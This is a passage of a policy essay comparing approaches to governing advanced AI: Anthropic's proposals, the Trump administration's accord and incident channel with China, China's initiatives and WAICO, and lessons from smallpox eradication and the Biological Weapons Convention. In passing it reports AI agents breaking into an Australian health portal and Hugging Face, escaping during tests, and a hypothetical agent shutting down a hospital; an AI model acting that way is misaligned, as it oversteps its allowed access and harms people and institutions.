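Recent diplomacy gives some support to the case for starting with democracies. Washington and Beijing agreed on an incident channel in September 2026, while American chip controls were in force. Denying China the best chips evidently doesn't rule out modest cooperation, but it could still rule out binding limits, which would require much more of China.

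### Anthropic's own interest

Anthropic would gain from much of what it proposes. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow, has just had two profitable quarters and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse and grants, for the sake of argument, that Amodei's concern is genuine, but he objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Amodei even says that coordinated pacing has the advantage of not requiring developers to sacrifice their commercial position, which appeals more to the leading company than to those behind it. Measures against distillation would also protect Anthropic from Chinese competitors, whose models are often cheaper.

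But some of the policy would cost the company money. Mandatory tests would apply to its own models, and a government could block their release. Chhabra told the Senate that in September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies worldwide that are majority-owned by Chinese firms. The company's financial stake doesn't settle whether the argument is right, but it is a reason to look for people who make the same argument and don't work for an AI company.

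*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, recommends preserving the American advantage in computing power for as long as possible and protecting technical secrets from Chinese spies. Alexander also argues that the United States can adopt safety rules without losing its lead. Treasury Secretary Bessent shares the fear of a Chinese lead, according to Amodei. Both positions are compatible with a coalition, but neither requires one, since the United States could try to stay ahead without promising its allies chips, common safety rules or a say in how fast it develops AI.

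## The case for national action without global rules

The Trump administration wants each country to govern AI under its own laws and rely on its own strength for protection. It will talk to a rival about particular dangers, but it won't accept rules that an international body writes or enforces. Unlike Amodei, the administration sees no need for even friendly democracies to coordinate their safety rules, though it wants to sell them American technology.

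*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026) is the fullest statement of this view. Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, gave the speech in New Delhi in February 2026. "We totally reject global governance of AI", he said, and recalled that Vice President Vance had tried to turn the previous summit, in Paris, from safety towards opportunity. The United States did not join the Paris summit's statement. Trump went further in a speech in Shenzhen, where he opposed "anything to control or stifle" the technology, A News reported. He also called AI "almost completely good" but said that people must manage its "bad elements" very carefully. The administration therefore accepts that AI has dangers, and its disagreement is mainly about who should manage them.

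### The White House accord

A government could reject global rules and still pass strict laws at home. So far the American approach is mostly voluntary. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its text at length. Each company promises four layers of control:

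1. It monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and use. It pays particular attention to cyberattacks and to biological and chemical threats, and makes sure that its models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An external auditor or evaluator makes an independent assessment.
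4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it names no common auditor or standard testing method, so a company could choose a lenient auditor and still comply. The companies agreed to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices. The text also states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

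The third layer resembles the embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed two weeks earlier. But he also wants governments to be able to block the release of a dangerous model, and none of the four layers allows that.

### Accountability and speed

Kratsios argues that AI policy should serve "the particular needs and interests of particular people", and so must be local. Indians and Americans may want different things from AI and accept different risks. Voters can replace a national government that misjudges them, but not the staff of an international regulator. He also warns that central control of AI, adopted in the name of safety, could become a tool of tyranny. That worry has some merit when applied to the more ambitious treaty proposals. A joint laboratory with the sole right to build powerful models would give great power to any government that came to dominate it.

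However, voters can only hold their own government accountable. When an OpenAI agent breached an Australian health data portal, Australians had no vote on the American policies under which OpenAI had built and tested the agent. Accountability to voters is a good reason for national control of harms that stay inside a country, but a much weaker one for harms that cross borders.

The administration's own arrangements also give American voters little information for judging its policy. Under the accord, the auditors report to a committee of the company's board. A separate framework, which supports an executive order of 2 June, covers the government's review of frontier models. In September, advocates of AI policy complained in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that the government had still not published that framework.

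The argument from speed is stronger. A government acting alone needs no foreign consent. In response to Anthropic's Mythos model, the US Treasury worked with the 11 largest American banks to fix flaws in their software and planned to do the same with smaller banks, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. The accord came less than three months after the break-in at Hugging Face, and no treaty is likely to be that quick. But the accord was quick partly because it requires so little. Six governments, like six companies, could agree within weeks to promises that nobody will enforce.

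Kratsios also worries about too much caution. He says that nuclear power could have been the basis of an age of abundance, but that fear left it largely unused for decades. He thinks that focusing on speculative risks protects established companies from competition and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. These objections apply to heavy national regulation as much as to global rules. A badly designed American law could protect large companies as much as a badly designed treaty could, because large companies can best afford the lawyers.

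He would rather regulate AI by sector and use, so that new rules build on the ones an industry already knows. This approach suits AI that reads X-rays or approves loans, but it works less well for loss of control, because an agent that escapes during a test may not yet belong to any sector.

### Global bodies as a brake

Trump has repeatedly warned that international governance could hold the United States back in its race with China, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation’ of AI* (2026). The reasoning is presumably that a cap on the size of training runs, for example, would set the leading country back a great deal, a country close behind less, and a country with no frontier developers hardly at all. In a body where each country has one vote, most members could therefore support the cap with little loss to themselves, and the country in second place would have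 a good reason to propose it.

The White House's AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race* (July 2025), similarly argues that international bodies have too often promoted burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies have tried to shape technical standards for facial recognition and surveillance. But it calls on American officials to use their position in these bodies to promote innovation and resist authoritarian influence, which is hard to reconcile with a total rejection of global governance.

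The danger of being outvoted is also smaller than it sounds, because a treaty binds only the states that join it, and the United States could refuse to join or insist on a veto. Technical standards are a more realistic worry, since a company that wants to sell abroad may have to follow a standard even if its government opposed it.

Kratsios tells other countries that international efforts are either "purely symbolic" or a sacrifice of national self-determination. There is good evidence for the charge of symbolism. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes the gathering at which he spoke as big on investment and thinner on binding commitments. According to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, the US government still signed the declaration, along with 91 other countries and international organisations, including China.

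But the administration is partly responsible for the weakness of these bodies. A global AI body will achieve little without the country that leads in AI, so its failure doesn't show what it could have done with American support. The choice between symbolic rules and a loss of self-determination also leaves out a third possibility, in which states accept limits in return for limits on others. The START treaties between Washington and Moscow worked that way, and few people would say they fit either description.

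### Strength as protection

In the Action Plan's foreword, Trump calls it a national security imperative to keep "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The administration treats the lead itself as protection, whereas Amodei values a lead chiefly for the time and bargaining power it provides. Treasury Secretary Bessent argues that American laboratories must keep their advantage to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

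The argument for staying ahead is strongest for cyberattacks, where a lead gives a country time to repair flaws before an enemy finds them. But a lead doesn't protect a country from its own models. The swarm that broke into Hugging Face ran on American models, and a more capable swarm would presumably have been harder to stop. The leading country may therefore be the first to face the danger of losing control of its AI.

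Bessent also treats strength as a condition for diplomacy. In May 2026 he said he did not think there would be any discussions with China on AI if China were leading. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Brookings analyst Kyle Chan similarly says that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him "more leeway" to approve talks. If that is right, the US could become unwilling to talk just when Chinese models became more dangerous than American ones.

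### National control in countries that do not lead

In New Delhi, Kratsios adapted the argument for countries without frontier developers. He argued for "real AI sovereignty", which he defined as owning and using the best available technology for the benefit of a country's own people. He accepted that no country can build everything itself, so he said governments should buy the best components now, mostly American ones, while their own companies learn to make some of them. To help, he announced loans and development finance, a programme to include local companies in American export packages, and a Tech Prosperity Corps of technically skilled volunteers.

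A country that runs AI on its own soil, with its own data and in its own languages, can apply its own laws to the system, which gives it more practical control than signing a declaration would. Kratsios is probably right that waiting for full self-sufficiency would leave most countries with nothing.

A country that buys American chips needs American permission to buy more. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the administration tightened its scrutiny of processor exports to several countries in the week of the Shenzhen summit. A buyer can pass any AI laws it likes and still have no say in how developers in California train the models it uses, or in what happens if a model escapes.

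Many governments at New Delhi seem to have wanted more influence over AI. Fortune reports hopes that middle powers could shape the technology and stop a handful of American and Chinese companies from taking most of the benefits. A middle power can hardly do that alone, so its wish for national control may be a reason to favour common rules.

Washington's attitude to common rules depends a good deal on who writes them. Kratsios says the United States would rather work with local technologies than impose global standards. Yet the Action Plan calls for exporting American standards together with American hardware and models. Bessent said in May that the government would adopt "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" on AI "and then roll those out to the world". If enough countries adopted them, they would become global rules without a global body, and other countries would have little influence over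 them.

### Why the administration accepts a warning channel

Although the US administration rejects global governance, it proposed the AI incident channel with China. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, Bessent put the idea to Chinese officials in Manhattan in September 2026 and left chip export controls out of the proposal.

Warning Beijing that an American agent has gone astray is consistent with opposing global rules. The warning places no limit on what American companies may build, and no third party judges whether they were careless. The administration has kept its other contacts with China similarly loose. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The later understanding on human control of military AI appeared in no written statement, according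 to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

Trump himself doesn't always make the distinction. On the same day that he promised to oppose anything that would control AI, he said that he and Xi both want regulations, according to a Fox News report cited by Mint. Perhaps he meant that each country should regulate itself, but he didn't explain.

### What a useful warning requires

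In the earlier example, an American AI agent accidentally shuts down a Chinese hospital. A warning would help only if the company noticed the incident and told the US government, officials decided it was serious enough to pass on, and someone in Beijing received and understood the message.

The U.S. and Chinese governments would need a similar idea of what counts as an incident. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder quoted by The Straits Times, asks whether it means a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements don't say who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

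The two governments don't even use the same name for the technology. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, and the American one promises a channel for "SI incidents" while the Chinese one uses "AI incidents". The difference matters if SI does not simply mean AI. An executive order of 29 September directs the US government to propose a federal definition of SI within 60 days. If the definition covered only the most advanced systems, an accident with an ordinary model might count as an incident in Beijing but not in Washington.

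A company's duty to inform its own government matters even more. Reports under the accord's four layers go up to the board, but none of the layers requires a company to tell a federal agency about an accident. Companies may do so anyway, and a serious break-in would be hard to hide for long. But a warning may only be useful in the first hours, when a company's lawyers are likely to urge caution.

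The channel could do harm if companies don't tell Washington about their accidents. Suppose officials in Beijing think the hospital's shutdown is equally likely to be an American accident or an American attack. They expect Washington to admit nine accidents in ten and never to announce an attack. If no warning comes, they should put the chance of an attack at 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05), or about 91%. If they had expected Washington to admit only one accident in five, the figure would be about 56%. So the more Beijing trusts the channel, the more it will suspect an attack when Washington is silent, even if Washington is silent only because the company hasn't told it about an accident.

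The distinction between a warning and a rule therefore still holds, but more narrowly. A shared list of reportable incidents would be a common rule, but it would cover only disclosure, and both countries could continue to build whatever they liked. Each country's legislature could create the duty to report without a global body, and the accord already acknowledges that its promises might become law.

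This would still take the administration further than it has gone. It would have to replace some voluntary promises with legal duties, partly to keep a promise to Beijing. It would also need to consider Chinese law, because a warning from Beijing would depend on what Chinese companies must tell their government.

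## What China proposes and what it objects to

The Chinese government wants common rules for AI and an end to US restrictions on sales of advanced chips. Its official documents treat these as parts of one demand, that countries should cooperate against the dangers of AI and none should keep the technology from the others. Amodei would accept some common rules but keep the chip controls, and the Trump administration opposes common rules as well.

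### The official texts

President Xi announced China's position in October 2023, about two weeks before the Bletchley summit. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) calls on countries to keep AI under human control, test systems according to their level of risk, and stop terrorists and organised criminals from misusing them. It also supports talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI. Within a week, China's ambassador had sent the text to the UN Secretary-General. The United Nations' *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023) lists the Biological Weapons Convention and the criminal use of information technology among the agenda items in its heading, so Beijing was already presenting AI alongside biosecurity and cybersecurity.

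In July 2025 China followed this with a longer plan, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025). Only one of its 13 sections is chiefly about safety. In that section, China asks governments to assess risks early, regulate systems in tiers, share information about threats and prepare for emergencies. Most of the rest concerns development, including data centres, energy, technical standards and help for poorer countries. This balance is deliberate, as China had already called for "equal emphasis on development and security" in 2023. A government with no AI industry may reasonably worry more about missing out on the technology than about losing control of it.

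China wants the UN to be the "main channel" for this work. Every country has a seat there, and the 2023 text calls for decisions by consensus. Consensus would keep the United States from being outvoted by the hostile majority that Trump seems to fear, but it would also let any state, including China, block a limit on its own laboratories. A UN process on those terms could probably agree on principles, but it would struggle to produce anything like the conditional treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose.

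Neither text proposes such a treaty. Of the measures on the five-step scale, China proposes shared information, emergency response, norms and even joint laboratories, but not inspectors or a cap on training.

### Equal access and the objection to chip controls

The 2023 initiative calls for all countries to have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their "size, strength, or social system". China opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold other countries back, and disrupting the supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". These objections are fairly obviously aimed at the United States, which had imposed broad export controls on advanced chips a year earlier. The reference to social systems would also rule out a coalition of democracies like the one Amodei proposes.

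In the 2025 plan China calls AI "an international public good", by which it means that powerful countries ought to share AI as if it were one. AI isn't a public good in Barrett's sense, because a seller can withhold chips and a developer can keep a model's weights secret. Publishing the weights comes closest to treating AI as a public good, and China encourages open-source AI in both documents. But anyone can download an open-source model, including the terrorists and criminals whom China wants to stop. The plan recommends safety guidelines for open-source developers, which may help with careless users but would do little to stop determined ones.

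In Shanghai in July 2026, Xi called for early warning and emergency response systems to keep AI under human control, according to *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). Under the same heading, he asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" and "placing one country's security over that of others". He also offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training programmes and seminars over five years.

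Xi made a similar appeal to Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that he wanted the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and make sure AI "always remains under human control". His proposal goes well beyond the understanding on military decisions that Bessent described, but it is also vaguer. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in the DigiChina forum, notes that "controllability" in Chinese AI policy can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

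Three days before that meeting, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. According to The Standard's *China's Xi calls for greater international cooperation on AI*, Chinese companies had been renting computing power from data centres in third countries, and the new rules were meant to stop this. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected.

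### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China now has its own institution for promoting these ideas. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an independent intergovernmental body headquartered there, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Indonesia, Brazil, Pakistan and Ethiopia among the signatories.

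By November the number of founding members had risen to 38, and China had been the first to ratify the agreement, according to a foreign ministry spokesman cited in La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*. The Russian site Клерк.ру, in *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026), gives 26 November as the date the agreement takes effect. Russia's decree accepting the agreement took effect the same day, so the site may have confused the two.

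No member of the G7 or the European Union had joined WAICO when it began, as The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* points out. Without the United States, WAICO could help its members obtain and use AI, but it couldn't settle how the two leading countries in AI should behave towards each other. Founding a separate body in Shanghai is also somewhat at odds with China's wish for the UN to be the main channel, although the agreement commits WAICO to the purposes of the UN Charter.

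Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China thinks that Beijing is competing with Washington over global governance and that it hopes to get developing countries to use Chinese AI systems. She considers the offer more attractive than earlier Chinese efforts because American frontier models are expensive and many governments resent following rules they did not help write. But she wants to see a broader range of members before calling it a success.

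Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that Iran's representatives proposed a department for AI ethics at WAICO's first meeting, in Beijing in November. They also asked for affordable access to computing power and models, and condemned technological restrictions in language close to that of China's 2023 initiative. Iran is only one member, and is under heavy sanctions, but many other members probably share its complaint about access.

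### Grades instead of a red line

Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank affiliated with the Ministry of State Security, made a more practical proposal in September 2026. He recommended a common vocabulary for AI risks and graded levels of response instead of one red line. Under his proposal, governments would not have to share the parameters of their models.

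A common vocabulary would deal with the mismatch between "SI incidents" and "AI incidents". Grading incidents by severity would help because a single red line allows only two outcomes. If an American AI agent entered a Chinese company's network and left without doing damage, either Beijing would have to treat it as a crisis or nobody would have to say anything. With grades, a minor intrusion might require a message between technical staff, and an attack by hundreds of agents might require a call between senior officials.

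Keeping the parameters secret makes the scheme acceptable to rivals, but it would leave them little means of checking each other's grades. The country where an incident began would usually know most about it and would have a reason to give it a low grade.

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University makes similar suggestions about the American alert proposal. In The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, he recommends designated contacts, a way of classifying incidents and procedures for emergency communication. He says the two countries need not trust each other first, as long as they recognise that they share vulnerabilities. But the system would also need officials to respond when contacted. When American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

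Neither man speaks for the government. Still, Liu's employer makes it likely that Chinese security officials at least know of his proposal.

### Rules and testing at home

China has had binding rules for generative AI since August 2023. Its Interim Measures apply to companies that offer chatbots and similar services to the Chinese public. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms, and the measures forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. They originally exempted organisations that developed models without offering them to the public, so they would not have covered an agent that escaped from a laboratory during a test, although Chinese hacking laws might have.

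Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a risk consultancy, says in the DigiChina forum that China still concentrates on the safety of applications and places only modest requirements on the general-purpose models behind them. The safety framework from TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, goes somewhat further, with a separate tier for advanced systems trained with around 10²⁶ FLOP, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*. That is about the threshold in President Biden's order, so the two countries have at least used similar definitions of the models that need most attention. But the Chinese framework is guidance, and companies can depart from it without breaking the law.

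China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) considers it a significant victory for a group of Chinese experts who had long warned of catastrophic risks. It also thinks the government backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in international discussions, and that this could conflict with the government's more immediate priority of economic growth. CnAISDA gives foreign institutes a contact in China, but it may have limited influence over Chinese developers.

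Anthropic's count showed that few of the developers publish safety results, but their leaders have begun to speak more openly. Tsinghua University's centre for international security (CISS) notes that Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of Zhipu have publicly discussed artificial general intelligence and stressed safety evaluation and responsible deployment. Published test results would show whether their companies follow these recommendations.

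Chinese safety tests also cover politics, which is a further difficulty. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's gave stock answers with no information about any programme. In sample questions for testing Chinese models, such cultural work falls under "undermining national unity". A model can therefore become "safer" by Chinese standards without becoming any less likely to help with a cyberattack. The 2025 action plan suggests platforms for countries to recognise one another's safety assessments. Washington could hardly accept that unless political tests were kept separate from tests for dangers such as cyberattacks.

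### Two readings of Beijing's motives

Some observers believe that China's leaders take the danger seriously. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects official statements supporting this view, including Xi's call to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". MIRI campaigns for an international halt to superintelligence, so it has a reason to look for encouraging remarks. Speeches to foreign audiences are also weak evidence because they are easy to make.

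Xi's remarks to his own officials are better evidence, because they are less likely to be meant to impress Washington. Arcesati says that Xi warned about loss of control in January, during a general discussion of future technologies at a Politburo study session. Lu adds that Xi spoke about AI safety in more detail than usual at a national science conference a few days before his Shanghai speech.

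A safety measure that required China to give something up would be even more convincing. Media reports suggest that Beijing may restrict access to Chinese open-source models, which would make them less popular abroad. But Arcesati points out that Beijing's motive could be fear of leaking technology rather than of what the models might do.

Others suspect that Beijing uses safety talks to loosen export controls and slow the United States down. It certainly uses them to argue against the controls, as Xi did in Shanghai. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at Natixis quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, says that China "needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls", and links Xi's warmth towards Trump to that need. But Beijing has not made relief from the controls a condition of modest cooperation, as the incident channel showed.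 Xi also repeated his appeal for coordination three days after Washington tightened the controls.

There is much less evidence that China wants to slow the leader. A government with that aim would probably propose a cap on the largest training runs, and China's main proposals do not include one. Its state media also did not welcome Amodei's essay calling on American companies to slow down. According to the newsletter writer Alberto, the state-run Global Times described the essay as an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The newspaper added that Amodei wanted to exclude China from global AI governance.

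The complaint about technological barriers is largely fair, but the charge of exclusion is exaggerated, since Amodei wants to negotiate with Beijing eventually. The paper's criticism doesn't prove that China would reject every slowdown, because the one Amodei described would have left the chip controls in place.

Lu's explanation for China's interest in AI safety doesn't assume that it is either sincerely alarmed or trying to deceive. She suggests that officials in Beijing treated the safety of general-purpose models as a distant concern while Chinese models lagged. Now that Chinese models are close to the frontier, the dangers are more relevant to China, and a country that wants to lead has to show that it takes them seriously. If she is right, this counts against Anthropic's view that talks are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead, because China might lose interest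 in safety if it fell far behind again.

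## What biosecurity cooperation has achieved

The history of biosecurity gives some idea of whether rivals would keep an agreement on AI. Governments have cooperated against disease for decades, even during the Cold War, and together they eradicated smallpox. They also signed a treaty banning biological weapons, but the Soviet Union broke it on an enormous scale. Their rules for reporting outbreaks only partly worked when Covid-19 appeared.

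### Smallpox eradication

In 1953 the head of the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, proposed a joint effort to eradicate smallpox. According to the Science History Institute's *Political Ills*, the United States thought the project too expensive and complicated, and the Soviet Union had left the organisation. The Soviets later returned, and in 1958 their delegate proposed it again. This time other governments agreed, after what *Re-assessing the Foundations* (Bhattacharya and Campani, 2020) calls intense diplomatic negotiations. But they provided hardly any money. Until 1966, WHO had at most one medical officer working on smallpox at its headquarters and four or five in the field, according to *Lessons and Benefits*, a chapter of WHO's official history of the campaign.

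WHO began a much larger smallpox eradication programme in January 1967, when the disease was endemic in 31 countries and territories. Each year 10 to 15 million people there caught it and probably 1.5 to 2 million died. The last natural outbreak was in Somalia in October 1977, and WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980. This is the only one of seven attempts to eradicate a human disease that has succeeded, according to *Smallpox Eradication*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

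The United States and the Soviet Union largely worked in different places. The Soviets gave more than 1.4 billion doses of vaccine between 1958 and 1979, mostly to Asian countries such as India and Afghanistan. The Americans gave more than 190 million doses, mainly to western and central Africa, where they also paid for almost everything except local salaries, petrol and vehicle repairs. These figures come from *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, another chapter of the official history.

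*From Russia without love* draws on the recollections of Donald Henderson, the American who led the smallpox eradication programme at WHO. It credits the Soviets with only "more than 300 million doses", but that figure may include only the vaccine they gave through WHO. The chapter *Smallpox Vaccine and Vaccination in the Intensified Smallpox Eradication Programme* shows that they gave about 700 million doses directly to other countries between 1961 and 1966 alone.

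International aid for the smallpox campaign totalled about $98 million between 1967 and 1979. The United States contributed $25 million of this and the Soviet Union $8.8 million, in addition to their ordinary dues to WHO. The Soviet figure is probably too low, because donated vaccine was entered in the accounts at an average of $17 per thousand doses, about half of what it cost industrialised countries to make. The countries that still had smallpox spent roughly another $200 million.

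Smallpox was a clear weakest-link problem because it kept returning to countries that had eliminated it. An epidemic spread from South Africa to Botswana, refugees carried smallpox back to Bangladesh in 1972, and it returned to Somalia from Ethiopia in 1976. Industrialised countries had no endemic smallpox after the 1950s, but they still had to vaccinate their people. In 1968, this cost the United States about $150 million, and complications from the vaccine killed nine Americans.

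The country with the least reason to act could therefore set the level of safety for everyone, as in Varian's model. In Brazil, South Africa and parts of eastern Africa, the common form of smallpox was mild and killed few people, so health officials gave it a low priority. Other countries could change those priorities by paying for the work. In Ethiopia, which also had the mild form, the United States spent nearly $2 million on helicopters so that staff could reach remote outbreaks.

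Eradicating smallpox was an excellent bargain for rich countries. The United States spent more on keeping the disease out in a single year than all donors spent on eradicating it in 13 years. Yet WHO struggled to raise the money. In February 1976, when Ethiopia was the only country known to have smallpox, Henderson warned that funds for the programme there would run out in April or May. The official history, partly written by people who ran the campaign, attributes this difficulty to donors' disappointment with an earlier attempt to eradicate malaria. Free-riding probably contributed too.

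Countries would stop vaccinating only if they believed that other countries were free of smallpox, and some governments had concealed cases. WHO therefore sent independent commissions of scientists to check, at least two years after a country's last known case. Indonesia told its commission in 1974 that it could go anywhere, see any records and question anyone, and most other countries followed this example. The 22 commissions visited 63 countries. Governments probably accepted these intrusive visits because they wanted to be certified free of smallpox and their vaccination records contained few military or commercial secrets.

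The superpowers didn't need to trust each other to do any of this. CSIS says that both wanted to stop travellers from bringing in smallpox and to show the world their strengths, and that eradication gave them a practical way to pursue détente. Sandakhchiev, who directed the Soviet virus laboratory Vector, recalls in *We'd Better Think Twice Before Eradicating All Smallpox Virus Stocks* that each side meanwhile suspected the other of turning smallpox research into weapons. According to Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet weapons programme who moved to the United States in 1992, the Soviets did prepare smallpox as a weapon, and Vector took part. Eradication would have made that weapon more dangerous, because countries had stopped vaccinating.

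### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids countries from developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring germs and toxins except in types and quantities that peaceful purposes justify. It also forbids equipment designed to spread them in war. The ban depends on purpose, so a laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. A ban on all dangerous germs would have stopped useful medical research, but a ban based on purpose is much harder to check because peaceful research and weapons work can look the same for a long time.

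The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A government that suspects another of violating it can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. The Council first voted on such a complaint in 2022, when Russia accused the United States of supporting weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Only China voted with Russia, and the United States, Britain and France voted against.

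#### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union helped negotiate the convention and then greatly expanded its weapons programme. It hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat until President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility in 1992.

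American officials suspected the truth about Sverdlovsk early on, but Western governments learned how large the Soviet programme was only after a Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. By then the Soviets had been breaking the convention for about 15 years.

In 1992, when relations between the former rivals were unusually good, Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to let one another visit suspicious sites. They visited several civilian laboratories, but the arrangement broke down within a few years. They couldn't agree on how to inspect the most important sites, and Russia never opened its main military laboratories.

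#### The failed protocol

From 1995, other governments tried to add checks to the convention by negotiating a protocol under which countries would declare certain laboratories, accept visits to them and allow investigations when another country suspected a violation. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that it wouldn't catch cheats and would put biodefence work and companies' trade secrets at risk.

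The first objection had some merit. Visits to declared laboratories reveal little about undeclared ones, and a factory can switch its fermentation tanks from weapons to vaccines fairly quickly. But visits would at least have made cheating harder, because a government would have had to keep its weapons work away from every declared site or hide it from the visitors. The United States offered no inspection system in place of the protocol.

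The convention's support unit in Geneva has about four staff, whereas the organisation that carries out inspections under the chemical weapons treaty has roughly 500. As a confidence-building measure, parties are supposed to declare their high-security laboratories, biodefence programmes and unusual outbreaks every year. Only about half do, and nobody checks whether the declarations are true.

In December 2022 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group to strengthen it, and verification was one of the group's topics. They hoped the group would finish by the end of 2025. But the convention still had no independent inspection body in November 2026, as Prior notes in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (2026). NTI, an American non-profit organisation, says in *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) that the convention faces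 "a defining test".

The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention decide by consensus, so a single government can block any reform. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, wants new measures to cover threats to agriculture and materiel as well as those that AI makes worse. This is reasonable, since an attack on crops could also do great damage, but covering more threats gives governments more to disagree about. Scientific advice may be an easier place to start. Lopez Conte (2026), in *UNIDIR advances dialogue on science and technology for the Biological Weapons Convention*, reports that it was among the subjects of recent talks held by the UN's disarmament research institute.

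The United States now speaks more favorably about verification. In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, using an AI verification system that everyone could trust. He did not explain how the system would work, and AI alone would not give inspectors access to a closed military laboratory.

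The convention has probably done some good. No government now openly claims a right to biological weapons, which makes it harder to recruit scientists or train soldiers to use them. But it is hard to tell how much of this is due to the treaty. President Nixon gave up the American programme in 1969, before the treaty existed, partly because his advisers doubted that the weapons had much military value.

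### Reporting outbreaks

The International Health Regulations require almost every country to warn the others about dangerous outbreaks. An older version covered only a few named diseases, such as cholera and plague. That left a gap when SARS, a new and often fatal respiratory disease, emerged in China in 2002 and officials there concealed its extent for months. Governments agreed on much broader rules in 2005. They work like this:

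1. Local health workers report an unusual event to the national authorities, who have 48 hours to assess an urgent report.
2. Officials ask whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it is likely to spread abroad, and whether other countries are likely to restrict travel or trade because of it. If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, they must notify WHO. They must always report a few diseases, including smallpox and new types of human influenza.
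3. The government notifies WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment, and then keeps sending information.
4. WHO can also follow up reports from other sources, such as newspapers. When it asks a government about one, the government must give at least an initial reply within 24 hours.
5. WHO's director-general takes advice from outside experts and decides whether to declare an international emergency. The director-general can then recommend measures but can't force any country to adopt them.

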